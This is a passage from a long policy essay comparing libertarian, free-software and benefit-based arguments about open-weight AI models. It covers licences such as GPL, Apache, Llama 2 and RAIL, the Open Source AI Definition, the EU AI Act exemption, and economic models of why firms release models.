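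In *Open vs. Closed*, Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), is as worried about governments as about companies. He expects open research to spread expertise, which would lead to more models and reduce the power of each. He gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the weights were public, the American company Perplexity could fine-tune a version to discuss them, which outsiders could not have attempted with a closed model. Stanley admits it is unclear how thoroughly such retraining works, especially if a developer has removed the facts from the training data.

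The argument applies even if today's developers mean well. Jeffries argues in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that an organisation consists of people who retire, quit or lose their jobs, so one that deserves trust today may not deserve it later. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) similarly says of the field's current leaders that "good intentions are not a governance system."

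Whether open models disperse power is an empirical question. The argument from dispersed power also fits awkwardly with libertarian rights, because a government could spread capable models widely by forcing every leading developer to publish its weights, or by funding open models with taxes. A libertarian has to reject the first policy and will usually reject the second. Stanley, by contrast, wants policymakers to support open research, and Brooks would let governments require independent tests before release. Both treat dispersed power as a goal for public policy, and neither defends an absolute right.

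### How libertarians differ from free software supporters

Libertarians and free-software advocates both talk about freedom, and they often borrow each other's phrases. *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, takes its title from Stallman's distinction and uses it to argue that governments should regulate illicit uses of AI and leave open models alone. But Stallman sees the developer of a proprietary program as the main threat to users' freedom, while a libertarian sees the main threat as whoever uses force, usually the state.

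Suppose a company sells a model on condition that the buyer does not alter it, and the buyer knows the terms, pays and is satisfied. A libertarian sees two parties exercising their freedom to make a contract, and would object only if the company had lied or someone had forced the buyer to sign. Stallman still considers the buyer wronged, because the terms deny the four freedoms.

| What happens | Libertarian view | Free software view |
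|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps a model private | Nobody is wronged | Nobody is wronged |
| A developer sells access but withholds the weights | A voluntary contract | An injustice to the customers |
| A licence forbids certain uses | Binding on those who agreed to it | The model is not free |
| A copyleft licence requires changed versions to carry the same freedoms | Acceptable as a contract; objectionable if it depends on copyright that the libertarian rejects | A protection for the next user |

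Copyleft divides libertarians because it works through copyright. Some regard copyright as ordinary property, so they think programmers may attach any conditions they like to their work. Others regard it as a monopoly that the state grants and enforces, since copying a file takes nothing from its author. They would object if a court stopped somebody from selling a closed version of a copyleft program, whereas Stallman would see that as copyleft working as intended. These libertarians might prefer a permissive licence, which needs less enforcement.

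The same disagreement affects whether a right to publish covers other people's work. Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, but when Meta's first Llama weights leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown requests to people who were sharing Meta's. A libertarian who accepts trade secrets and copyright can side with Meta. One who rejects both might still blame whoever broke a promise to keep the weights confidential, but would have little reason to pursue strangers who had made no such promise.

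A libertarian therefore opposes any ban on open release but has no ground for demanding that developers release their models openly. If every leading developer kept its weights secret, a libertarian could regret the decision, build a rival model or stop buying from them, but would need the freedom-based or benefit-based argument to show that the developers had done something wrong.

### When strangers bear the risk

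Libertarians do not defend a right to harm people. If someone uses a model to empty a stranger's bank account, they violate the stranger's property rights, and the state may punish them. It is harder to decide how the law should treat someone who publishes a model that others may misuse. Chilson and Whitehair want the law to target specific uses after they cause concrete harm, whether the model is open or closed. Like Stallman's reliance on the law, this approach is weakest when no penalty could repair the harm.

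Suppose a million people download a model and one of them uses it to make a virus that kills thousands. Banning the model would have meant using force against 999,999 people who harmed nobody, but punishing the offender afterwards does not save the victims. Jeffries responds to such fears by saying that free societies let people take risks for themselves. But the virus's victims did not choose the risk, so this principle does not justify imposing it on them.

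A libertarian can accept that imposing a serious risk on someone violates their rights. If a man stores unstable explosives beside his neighbour's house, the neighbour can act before they explode. Publishing weights differs because the danger depends on what somebody else later chooses to do. A shop that sells a lighter is not to blame if the customer uses it to burn down a house, but it would share the blame if the customer had announced the plan beforehand. A developer that publishes a dangerous model falls between these two cases, because it does not know which user will misuse the model but, with enough users, can be nearly certain that somebody will.

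If near certainty of harm is enough to make the developer responsible, the right to publish has an exception whose size depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. The libertarian must then weigh risks much as in the benefit argument, though with a strong presumption in favour of liberty. Otherwise, the right remains absolute, and strangers must bear any danger that a release creates. The American rule on direct and irreparable damage is closer to the first position, but a harm that depends on another person's crime might not count as direct.

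Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let people post any open model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. Leicht expects in *Locked Down* that, without intervention, open models will eventually pose the dangers that today's leading models do. Defenders of release can answer that governments could intervene elsewhere. Brooks mentions companies that sell synthetic DNA or fertiliser, banks that block suspicious payments, and security firms that repair software. Such measures may reduce the danger enough in some fields, which makes Zvi's dilemma less strict than it looks. But a law that forces laboratories to screen every customer is also coercion, and it falls on businesses that did not publish the model. A consistent libertarian would have to explain why such a law is more acceptable than restricting the model.

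### Power that needs no force

Companies can also exercise a great deal of power without coercing anyone. Ball's essay describes how an investor built a customised version of GPT-4 that answered questions about court documents in the Jeffrey Epstein case. OpenAI blocked it without giving a reason. A libertarian would have called this censorship if a government had done it, but OpenAI was deciding what its own servers would do, so it violated nobody's rights. The investor's remedy was to find another model.

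That remedy is adequate when good alternatives exist. If three companies controlled every capable model and all refused the same topics, customers would still be formally free to leave but would have no useful alternative. Konwinski notes that training a leading model now costs billions of dollars and that universities can hardly obtain the computing power they need. High costs can keep competitors out even if the state does nothing to stop them.

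Libertarians often reply that private power depends on the state more than it seems to. Licensing rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this complaint in July 2026, warning against "bureaucratic controls" driven partly by companies "seeking regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the firms they regulate (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). A libertarian who rejects intellectual property could add that closed developers rely on courts and sanctions to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation.

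A government could remove the barriers named in this reply, but processors would still cost money. A person who depends on a company for their work may have to accept its terms even though nobody has threatened them. Under the libertarian argument, this dependence is at most a misfortune. Anyone who considers it unjust needs a broader idea of freedom than the absence of force, such as Stallman's.

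### Dean Ball's post and the replies

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post on X (quoted in cloudmagazin, 2026), challenging people who favour both open models and rapid progress. He had advised the White House on AI policy and was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He reasoned that if a free rival soon matches every leading model, companies cannot earn back the billions they spend on training and will invest less. He thought open models spread existing abilities about as quickly as closed models do, but slow the development of new abilities.

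Interconnects' *Kimi K3* records that Ball was continually surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so excited about open weights. One explanation is that some of them value open weights because governments find them hard to control, and might accept slower progress in exchange. But if a repressive government cannot withdraw the weights, neither can a democratic government that has good reason to, so people who defend open weights on these grounds need to address the problem of harm to strangers.

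Ball also predicted that, in a world dominated by open weights, the state would have to provide AI as public infrastructure if private companies could not profit from leading models. He called this "full AI communism", and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that he described this future as "a dystopian hellscape".

Stout answers that "a commodity is not communism". Private companies and volunteers already supply open source software without the state, and Linux became the basis of large businesses. He argues that customers choosing a free model over an expensive one is ordinary competition. He adds that Ball cannot believe both that the most advanced models will stay valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment behind them. But both could be true, since a new medicine can be valuable to patients and still attract no investors if competitors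 may copy it at once. Stout's comparison with Linux is also uncertain, because many contributors could build Linux in pieces, while a leading model requires an enormous investment before anyone can use it.

Even if Ball is right about investment, that does not refute the libertarian argument, because nobody has a right to profits that depend on stopping others from giving their work away. A libertarian could share his dislike of state-provided AI and oppose taxes to fund it, while still defending everyone's right to publish weights.

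The angriest replies concerned another part of the post, in which Ball guessed that the Trump administration would come to see regulatory risk as its best weapon against Chinese open-weight models. He thought fear and doubt about future rules would put most American companies off using them, without a formal ban, according to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. Critics called this regulatory capture, and Sacks rejected the use of uncertainty as a weapon. Ball explained that he was predicting this, not recommending it, and that he supported open models until they became too dangerous. Interconnects also says he personally supports open models, but notes his employer's interest in the matter.

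Deliberate uncertainty would be hard to challenge in court, because when a company quietly avoids a model, there is no refusal or penalty for a judge to review. The judges in Bernstein's case recognised a similar danger, quoting an earlier Supreme Court opinion that unlimited official discretion "intimidates parties into censoring their own speech", even if officials never abuse it. A libertarian who opposes only formal bans would overlook this pressure.

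## How licences and definitions express each argument

A developer who accepts any of these arguments still has to turn it into terms that other people can rely on, and a licence sets those terms for a particular model. A definition specifies which licences and files a release must include to use a label such as "open source", so that users do not have to study every licence themselves.

### The Open Source Definition

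The Open Source Initiative adopted the Open Source Definition in 1998. Perens had drafted its text the year before as guidelines for Debian, which needed a rule for deciding what it could distribute. A licence has to meet all ten criteria. One is free redistribution, so a licence may not stop people from selling or giving away copies, or charge them for doing so. Two others forbid discrimination against persons or groups, such as a single company, and against fields of use, such as weapons research.

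Even a vague moral condition disqualifies a licence. The licence of JSON, a widely used data format, adds one sentence to otherwise permissive terms: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) notes that this restricts use and so violates the definition. It adds that most users could convince themselves they were doing nothing evil, which makes the condition hard to enforce.

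The freedom-based argument supports these criteria because they protect users' freedom to run a program for any purpose and to share it. Stallman also makes a practical case for them in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. An operating system combines hundreds of components. If one programmer banned meat processing, another banned only pork, and a third allowed every vegetable except spinach, users would have to check all those licences before each task. Stallman expects that most would switch to proprietary systems. A libertarian does not object to the definition, since nobody has to adopt it, but would also let developers offer stricter terms.

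Debian's developers test licences against imaginary cases. In one, a dissident in a totalitarian state wants to share a modified program secretly with friends, so a licence fails if it makes people publish their changes. In another, an evil corporation hires the program's author, and a licence fails if the author could then take away users' freedoms. The second test addresses Jeffries's worry about organisations that deserve trust today but may not later.

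### Four licences

The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who passes on a changed program under the GPL must also supply its source code, which the licence defines as the preferred form for making changes. The GPL was designed for programs and doesn't settle whether the source code of a fine-tuned model would be only the new weights or would also include the examples used in the fine-tuning. It also doesn't require a company that fine-tunes a model and sells access through its own server to supply source code, because the company passes on no copy. A variant called the Affero GPL closes this gap for programs by entitling people who use a modified version over a network to its source code.

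Apache 2.0 requires much less. People who pass on the work must keep its copyright notices and mark the files they have changed, but they may sell their own version as a closed product. Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model and builds it into a locked medical scanner. The manufacturer had all four freedoms, but a hospital that buys the scanner cannot change the version inside it, although it can still download the original model.

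Meta's licence for Llama 2 lets most people use, change and share the model for free, with two main kinds of restriction. First, companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that passes that number later doesn't need it. Llama 3.2's licence has the same limit. Second, the Llama 2 licence bans certain uses, including harassing people, building military weapons and failing to tell users about a system's known dangers. The user limit breaks the Open Source Definition's rule against discriminating against persons or groups, and the banned uses break its rule against restricting fields of use.

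The harassment ban and the user limit in Meta's licence need different justifications. The ban protects other people, while the limit mainly protects Meta from competitors. The benefit argument can support the limit only indirectly, if Meta would not otherwise have released the model.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) forbid harmful uses. One type, OpenRAIL, has no other restrictions on use, so people may sell or modify the model as long as they impose the same bans on whoever receives it. OpenRAIL works like copyleft, except that people have to pass on prohibitions as well as permissions.

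| Licence | Freedom-based argument | Benefit-based argument | Libertarian argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL (copyleft) | Strongly for, because later users keep the freedoms | For, if shared improvements outweigh the loss of companies that avoid copyleft | For, as a contract; some libertarians object to enforcing it through copyright |
| Apache 2.0 (permissive) | For, although later versions may be closed | For, where wide adoption matters most | For, and it needs little enforcement |
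| Llama 2 | Against both the user limit and the banned uses | For, only if Meta would otherwise have released less | For, as a contract with those who accept it |
| RAIL | Against the banned uses | For, if the bans prevent more harm than they cause by discouraging legitimate work | For, as a contract with those who accept it |

All four licences assume that the developer has rights to license, which is uncertain for weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, and uses the word "terms" for them because a licence may not be the right legal instrument. If copyright does not cover weights, a developer can enforce conditions only as a contract. Someone who received the weights from a friend without agreeing to any terms might be free to ignore both copyleft and use restrictions. This would matter little for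 Apache 2.0, which imposes few conditions.

### The dispute over responsible AI licences

On its website, RAIL gives the example of a tool that can speed up cancer diagnosis but also serve a powerful surveillance system. Developers who publish such a tool have little control over how others use it. Contractor and colleagues, several of whom belong to RAIL, argue that companies' ethical guidelines are not enforceable and that legislation lags behind the technology. A developer worried about misuse could withhold the work, as OpenAI at first did with most of its GPT-2 model. Contractor and colleagues present use restrictions as a less extreme choice and a complement to legislation.

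They also argue that developers know the weaknesses of their own models, and they illustrate this with sample clauses for existing systems. One system captioned pictures and always guessed, even about objects that were not in its training data. The sample clause forbade using it to describe scenes to people with impaired sight, who might be harmed if it was wrong. Another clause restricted a weather model to the northeastern United States, where its training data came from.

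Contractor and colleagues offered these clauses as examples of what was possible, not as recommendations, but the clauses show a problem with the approach. Even if someone corrected the weather model's weakness by fine-tuning it on European data, the clause would still forbid forecasts for Europe. A blind person who understood the risk might prefer an unreliable description to none, but the developer would already have made that decision for them. A warning in the documentation would tell both users about the risks without restricting what they do.

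Many developers nevertheless adopted such licences. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the licences of 174,163 model repositories on the Hugging Face website. The share with RAIL licences rose from 1 percent in September 2022 to 24 percent in January 2024, second only to Apache at 38 percent, though RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads. Much of the growth followed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who adapts an OpenRAIL model must carry over its restrictions, so many of these developers probably inherited the licence rather than choosing it.

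McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's, and sorted them into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differed on medical and military uses. A developer who combines models under several of these licences will probably have to obey the strictest. A developer whose project contains GPL code may be unable to use OpenRAIL. These conflicts are a mild form of the confusion Stallman predicted. McDuff and colleagues proposed an online tool that would assemble licences from standard clauses, which would make the licences easier to read but not remove the conflicts between them.

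How much harm these licences prevent is unknown. *Behavioral Use Licensing* acknowledges that a developer has to discover a violation and then usually go to court. It considers deterrence more promising, because large organisations check the terms of any software they use. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, questioned whether one such licence was meant to pursue abusers or to express concern, because its wording was so loose. By 2025 similar clauses covered Google's Gemma and many of DeepSeek's models, but *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) still called for research on whether they worked.

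Stallman expects use restrictions in licences to achieve little. A ban on fraud is superfluous where fraud is already a crime. A ban on torture fails because developers enforce licences through the courts, and a state that tortures people will not let its courts stop it. A restriction could still do some good where a harmful use is legal and the company respects licences. For example, an insurer might drop a plan to infer customers' illnesses from their personal data after its lawyers noticed that the licence banned this. But a private developer would then be forbidding something that the legislature had left legal. Stallman thinks developers should not have such power, and compares these restrictions to selling pens with conditions on what people may write.

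The Free Software Foundation's April 2026 statement against use restrictions was aimed at these licences. Its summary, reproduced in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), calls any software licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". According to the passages in Slashdot, the foundation also considers the licences misleading, because a developer can use one to advertise its ethics while withholding the code and training data, and so keep its power over users. It adds that a restriction may prevent people from using a program for the common good. To reduce injustice, it recommends public support for free tools, strong copyleft, and entrusting copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce copyleft.

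The complaint about marketing is fair, since a list of banned uses gives users no control over a model. But RAIL licences are meant to protect people other than the user, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake video, and copyleft does nothing for her. The two sides disagree mainly about who should protect her. Stallman would leave it to the law. McDuff and colleagues agree that governments are better placed to do so in the long term, but defend licences as a stopgap until legislation arrives. Their case is therefore weaker wherever a legislature has since banned the use in question.

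### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, but nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for an AI model. The Open Source Initiative worked with volunteers for two years to develop an answer, and released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. The initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, admitted to "the occasional heated exchange" during the process and called the result a starting point (BigDATAwire, 2024).

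The definition requires the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require all the data. According to the initiative's answers, what a developer must provide depends on the legal status of each part of the data.

| Training data | Example | What the developer must provide |
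|---|---|---|
| Open | Texts that anyone may copy and pass on | The data itself |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can inspect while they remain online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | A newspaper archive that is for sale | Full details of where to get it, even for a fee |
| Unshareable | Patients' medical records | A detailed description of what it is and how the developer collected it |

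A hospital could use the description of another hospital's records to assemble a similar collection from its own patients and train a new version of the model. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about an earlier draft, compares this to a dish whose cook names all the ingredients, says where to buy them and gives full instructions.

The initiative's main reason for this compromise is legal. The developers of Pythia trained it on a public collection of texts called the Pile, which disappeared from its website after an allegation of copyright infringement. The Pile appears to be legal to share in Japan, but its status in the European Union is unclear. If a definition required the data itself, Pythia might be open source in one country and not in another, or stop being open source years after its release. All Things Open adds that EU law lets developers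 train on some copyrighted texts that they may not redistribute. Some training methods also never gather the data into a collection that developers could publish. In federated learning, for example, the data stays on many separate devices, which send back only adjustments to the model.

The initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open source models to a tiny niche, while closed models would be trained on everything. This benefit-based argument does little to persuade the Free Software Foundation, which wants the data so that users can control their computing.

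Critics of the compromise can object that it leaves too much to judgement. Two people might disagree about whether a description is detailed enough or whether a retrained model is equivalent, and the initiative validates only legal documents, not individual systems. Its own assessments of Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, differ. The post about the draft lists Falcon among the models that fail because they don't share information about their data, while the later answers say it would probably pass if its legal terms changed. The rule also gives developers little reason to prefer shareable data, since they can train on private records and still qualify.

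Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, raises a different objection. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, he criticises a "one size fits all" approach and asks for a spectrum instead. A spectrum would describe releases more accurately, but a customer or a court often needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a release is open source.

Critics also object that people from AI companies took part in the drafting. The initiative acknowledges that it consulted AI developers, and the volunteers concluded that training code matters more than training data for modifying a model. That conclusion suits any company that wants to keep its data private. But overall, the definition gave large companies little of what they might have wanted. Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, two models from the research group LLM360 and Google's older T5 passed the volunteers' tests, while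 Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, X's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM would probably pass without its use restrictions. A definition written to please Meta would have required only the weights and let licences ban certain uses. The companies' involvement is a reason to examine the rule on data closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

Debian, whose guidelines became the original definition, tried to settle the same question in 2025. Mo Zhou, one of its developers, proposed a project-wide vote on a rule that a model under a free licence would still fail the guidelines if its training data or training program was missing. The rule would have kept such models out of Debian's main collection and affected small, older models inside ordinary programs. Some developers thought the demand for data excessive, and Zhou withdrew the proposal in May before anyone voted, leaving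 decisions to the team that checks the licence of each new package.

Debian had faced something similar in 2004, when its developers extended their promise of freedom from software to everything in the system. The release manager concluded that he could no longer make exceptions for documentation, and the developers then voted overwhelmingly to postpone applying the change until the next release. They accepted the strict principle but would not delay a release for it. A strict rule on training data would probably have met the same resistance.

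### Why the definition is worth money

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. It exempts a model from these duties if the developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, mostly the most capable ones. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, note that it also doesn't cover models that developers make money from.

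The Act thus requires fewer files than the Open Source AI Definition does. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues report that under Singapore's framework for generative AI, an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it, including the data, while an American bill of 2023 mentioned open-source models without defining them. A French government centre for digital regulation, quoted in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, prefers very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage", a condition that would disqualify them under the Open Source Initiative's rules.

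Once the label brings a legal advantage, a developer can compare the cost of earning it with the cost of going without it. Qiu and colleagues describe this choice as a game between two companies. The regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulatory costs a developer will face if its model falls below this threshold. The developer and a specialist company, such as a maker of medical software, then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the developer decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in fine-tuning it. More openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but reduces the developer's revenue from selling access.

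The developer keeps the model closed if

p < θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

where

- p is the regulatory cost of staying below the threshold, which the authors call a penalty
- θ is the threshold
- α₀ is the model's quality before fine-tuning
- α₁ is its quality afterwards, which also stands for the revenue it earns
- δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model
- ε is the gain in reputation from a fully open model, as a share of revenue
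- c is the cost of hosting, as a share of revenue.

The right-hand side is the net cost of making the model open enough to meet the threshold. It equals the cost of documenting and releasing the model plus the lost revenue, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on hosting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α₀ and α₁ are both worth $100 million, the developer's share is 50 percent, the gain in reputation is 15 percent and hosting costs 1 percent. The expression in brackets is then $134 million. With a threshold of 0.2, opening up costs the developer $26.8 million, so a penalty of $30 million is enough to make it comply. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.3, opening up costs $40.2 million, and the developer closes the model and pays the penalty, so the stricter threshold leads to less openness. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of $60 million, the developer would lose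 money either way and would withdraw the model from the market.

A developer loses more by opening a better model, so a penalty that is enough to make it open a mediocre model may have no effect when the model is excellent. For weak models, Qiu and colleagues find that a suitable rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share. For stronger models, the rule can at best move money from the developer to the specialist, though the fine-tuned model may still improve. They also find that a developer who complies because of the rule opens the model only as far as the threshold. If a law requires weights but not data, as the European one does, it gives such a developer no reason to publish the data.

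The paper acknowledges that its game has only two companies and leaves out the safety risks of more capable models. Its single scale also hides the disputes over RAIL and training data. A model with public data and a list of banned uses might score the same as one with secret data and an Apache licence. Yet the Free Software Foundation would reject both, and the European exemption might cover only one.

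In practice, the European "penalty" for most closed models is the cost of preparing documents, which is small compared with a leading model's revenue. The game therefore implies that the exemption is unlikely to persuade a developer to publish the weights of a model it was selling access to. The exemption is more likely to influence a developer that already publishes weights and could qualify by dropping a licence clause.

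## Why companies give models away

A company that trains an expensive model and then lets anyone download it must have a reason beyond avoiding paperwork, though less paperwork might persuade it to drop a licence clause. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied a similar puzzle in ordinary software in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), asking why good programmers worked on free programs without pay. Part of their answer was that anyone can see who wrote which part of an open program, so good work later earns its author the respect of other programmers and better job offers.

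Companies need a different reason. Lerner and Tirole argued that a company can gain by releasing a program if people then buy more of something else from it. Release pays when

extra profit on the related product > profit given up on the program

Giving a program away is easiest when it earns little anyway, perhaps because a competitor has overtaken it. Netscape was in roughly that position in 1998, when it gave away its browser partly to sell more server software.

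### Free models and the products that go with them

Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. Nobody can run a language model without processors, so models and computing are complements.

Suppose 1,000 companies are considering an AI service, and its value to them ranges evenly from zero to $100,000 a year. Each would need a model and computing power. A developer charges $40,000 a year for the only suitable model. A cloud company provides the computing power at a cost to itself of $10,000 per customer, and charges whatever price earns it the most profit. Then someone releases an equally good model for free.

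| | Model costs $40,000 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Total price of the service | $75,000 | $55,000 |
| Number of customers | 250 | 450 |
| Cloud company's profit | $6.25 million | $20.25 million |
| Model developer's revenue | $10 million | $0 |

The cloud company gains $14 million a year, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount to produce the free model itself. Each customer keeps only $20,000 of the $40,000 saving, because the cloud company raises its own price by the other $20,000.

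In reality, several cloud companies compete, so customers would keep more of the saving. A cloud company that funded the free model would also share the new business with rivals that had paid nothing. This is less of a problem for a chipmaker that supplies most of the cloud companies, because it sells more chips whichever one wins the customers.

A seller of computing has good reason to want other companies' models to be free, and perhaps to release one of its own to undercut them. But if the cloud company in the example owned the only suitable model, it could keep the model closed, sell it together with the computing for $55,000, and earn the same $20.25 million. Selling a complement therefore gives a company much less reason to give away a model that nobody else can match.

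In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, finds the same pattern in the history of software. Microsoft at first fought open source but later supported Linux on its cloud service, and Amazon's cloud business sold access to open programs it did not own. Taboga concludes that companies controlling a bottleneck, such as computing or the relationship with the customer, benefit when everything used alongside it becomes cheap.

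### What companies hope to get from donating software

Executives sometimes state their motives openly. When Meta released Llama 2, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that "openness isn't altruism" and that Meta believed it was in its own interest. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) looks for such motives more systematically, in 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. The software was already open, but by donating it the companies gave up sole control to a body in which competitors could take part on equal terms.

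Osborne collected companies' presentations proposing 40 of the donations, and blog posts about most of those donations. He also received completed questionnaires from the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two people who worked for the foundation. He sorted the motives into social, economic and technological ones, and separated employees' motives from their companies'.

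| | Employees | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Giving something back, personal reputation | Shared control of the project, giving something back, corporate reputation |
| Economic | Career prospects, help from the foundation's staff | New contributors, lower development costs, outside funding, recruitment |
| Technological | Keeping a project alive, freedom to use better tools | Wider adoption, faster development, better software, influence over industry standards |

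All 16 maintainers said attracting new contributors was important. Wider adoption mattered to 88 percent, the company's reputation to 75 percent, and influence over industry standards to 63 percent. One maintainer expected his team to carry on with the same work while a community helped the team achieve its own goals.

Developers pushed for the donation in 38 percent of cases, and managers decided on it in 44 percent. One developer donated a program he called his "baby" because he was leaving the company and feared that the company would let the project die. At a consultancy, clients asked what would happen to a program they depended on if the team that wrote it disappeared. One of the program's maintainers thought that only this pressure had persuaded senior managers to open it in the first place.

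The most valuable donation in the sample was PyTorch, Meta's toolkit for building neural networks. Maintainers of other projects guessed that Meta wanted to make it the industry standard, and one called the donation "a death knell to TensorFlow", Google's rival toolkit. This is only informed speculation, because none of PyTorch's maintainers answered the questionnaire. The donation only partly fulfilled the hope of outside help. A study by Yue and Nagle, cited by Osborne, found that chipmakers contributed more to PyTorch afterward, but Meta contributed much less, and total activity did not rise. Chips are a complement to PyTorch, so chipmakers had a reason to make sure it ran well on theirs.

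Osborne discloses that he worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor. The maintainers who chose to answer may also have been prouder of their donations than those who did not. His study covers programs, not models, but he expects reputation, adoption, lower costs and influence over standards to matter for models too, and he expects companies to hope for new contributors. The hope for contributors is less realistic for a model, because outsiders cannot send a developer corrections to weights as they can to code. A company that publishes only weights is more likely to gain many users familiar with its model than to gain new contributors.

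### Fees, openness and a rival

Users who are familiar with a developer's model are valuable to the developer if they stay, but publishing more can make it easier for them to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It has a developer, a rival developer that arrives later, and a customer that turns the first developer's language model into a product, such as a coding assistant.

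In the first period the developer chooses a fee, w₁, which is either high (w_H) or low (w_L). It also chooses how open to be, η, between 0 and a maximum, η_max. Openness here combines weights, documentation, tools and legal rights, measured by how much they reduce the customer's work. The customer then decides how much effort, Q₁, to spend on adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more, and Xu and colleagues choose their units so that effort, quality and use are all the same number. The customer earns θ per unit of use and pays the fee out of it. Adapting the model costs it

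c × Q₁² / (1 + η)

where c sets the general level of costs. The most profitable effort for the customer is therefore

Q₁ = (1 + η) × (θ − w₁) / 2c

so the customer does more when the developer is more open or charges less.

In the second period the rival offers a similar model at the low fee. The developer has to match that fee to have any chance of keeping the customer, and both developers are now fully open. The customer compares two costs:

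- Staying: c × Q₂² / [(1 + kQ₁) × (1 + η_max)]
- Switching: c × Q₂² / [(1 + η) × (1 + η_max)]

The number k measures how much the customer's experience with the first model helps it to go on using that model. Experience makes staying cheaper. What the developer published in the first period makes switching cheaper, because the customer can reuse published tools and methods with the rival's model. The customer stays if

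kQ₁ ≥ η

In other words, experience has to help at least as much as the published material helps the rival. For a given fee, this sets a limit on how open the developer can be without losing the customer:

limit = k(θ − w₁) / [2c − k(θ − w₁)]

The developer earns w₁ × Q₁ in the first period, plus w_L × Q₂ in the second if the customer stays. Three strategies are worth considering. Under Harvest, the developer charges the high fee, opens fully and accepts that the customer will leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but opens only as far as the limit. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which raises the limit by encouraging use, and opens as far as the new limit.

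Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with θ = 5, c = 1, w_H = 2.5, w_L = 0.5 and η_max = 1.5. With those values, the developer's total profit depends on k as follows.

| | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from Harvest | **7.81** | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| Profit from Defend | 6.79 | **7.92** | 8.80 |
| Profit from Dominate | 5.08 | 7.16 | **9.49** |
| Fee under the best strategy | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
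| Openness under the best strategy | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.41 |

When k is 0.1, experience with the model gives the customer little reason to stay. The developer opens the model fully, the customer's effort is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125, and the developer earns 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81 before the customer leaves. To keep the customer at the high fee, the developer would have to cut openness to 0.14, and it would lose more from reduced use than it would earn in the second period.

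When k is 0.2, it becomes worthwhile for the developer to keep the customer. The limit at the high fee is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, so the developer withholds most of what it could publish. The customer's effort falls to 1.67, and the developer earns 4.17 from it. But the customer stays and uses the model more in the second period, which earns the developer another 3.75.

When k is 0.26, the developer does best by cutting its fee to 0.5. The customer's effort then rises to 5.42, which builds up enough experience for the developer to raise openness to 1.41 without losing the customer. The developer earns only 2.71 in the first period but 6.78 in the second.

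Openness therefore falls and then rises as experience becomes more important. Under Harvest the developer has given up on keeping the customer, while under Dominate it is confident of doing so. The two look much alike to an outsider who sees only what the developer publishes, so the fee is a better clue to the motive than openness is.

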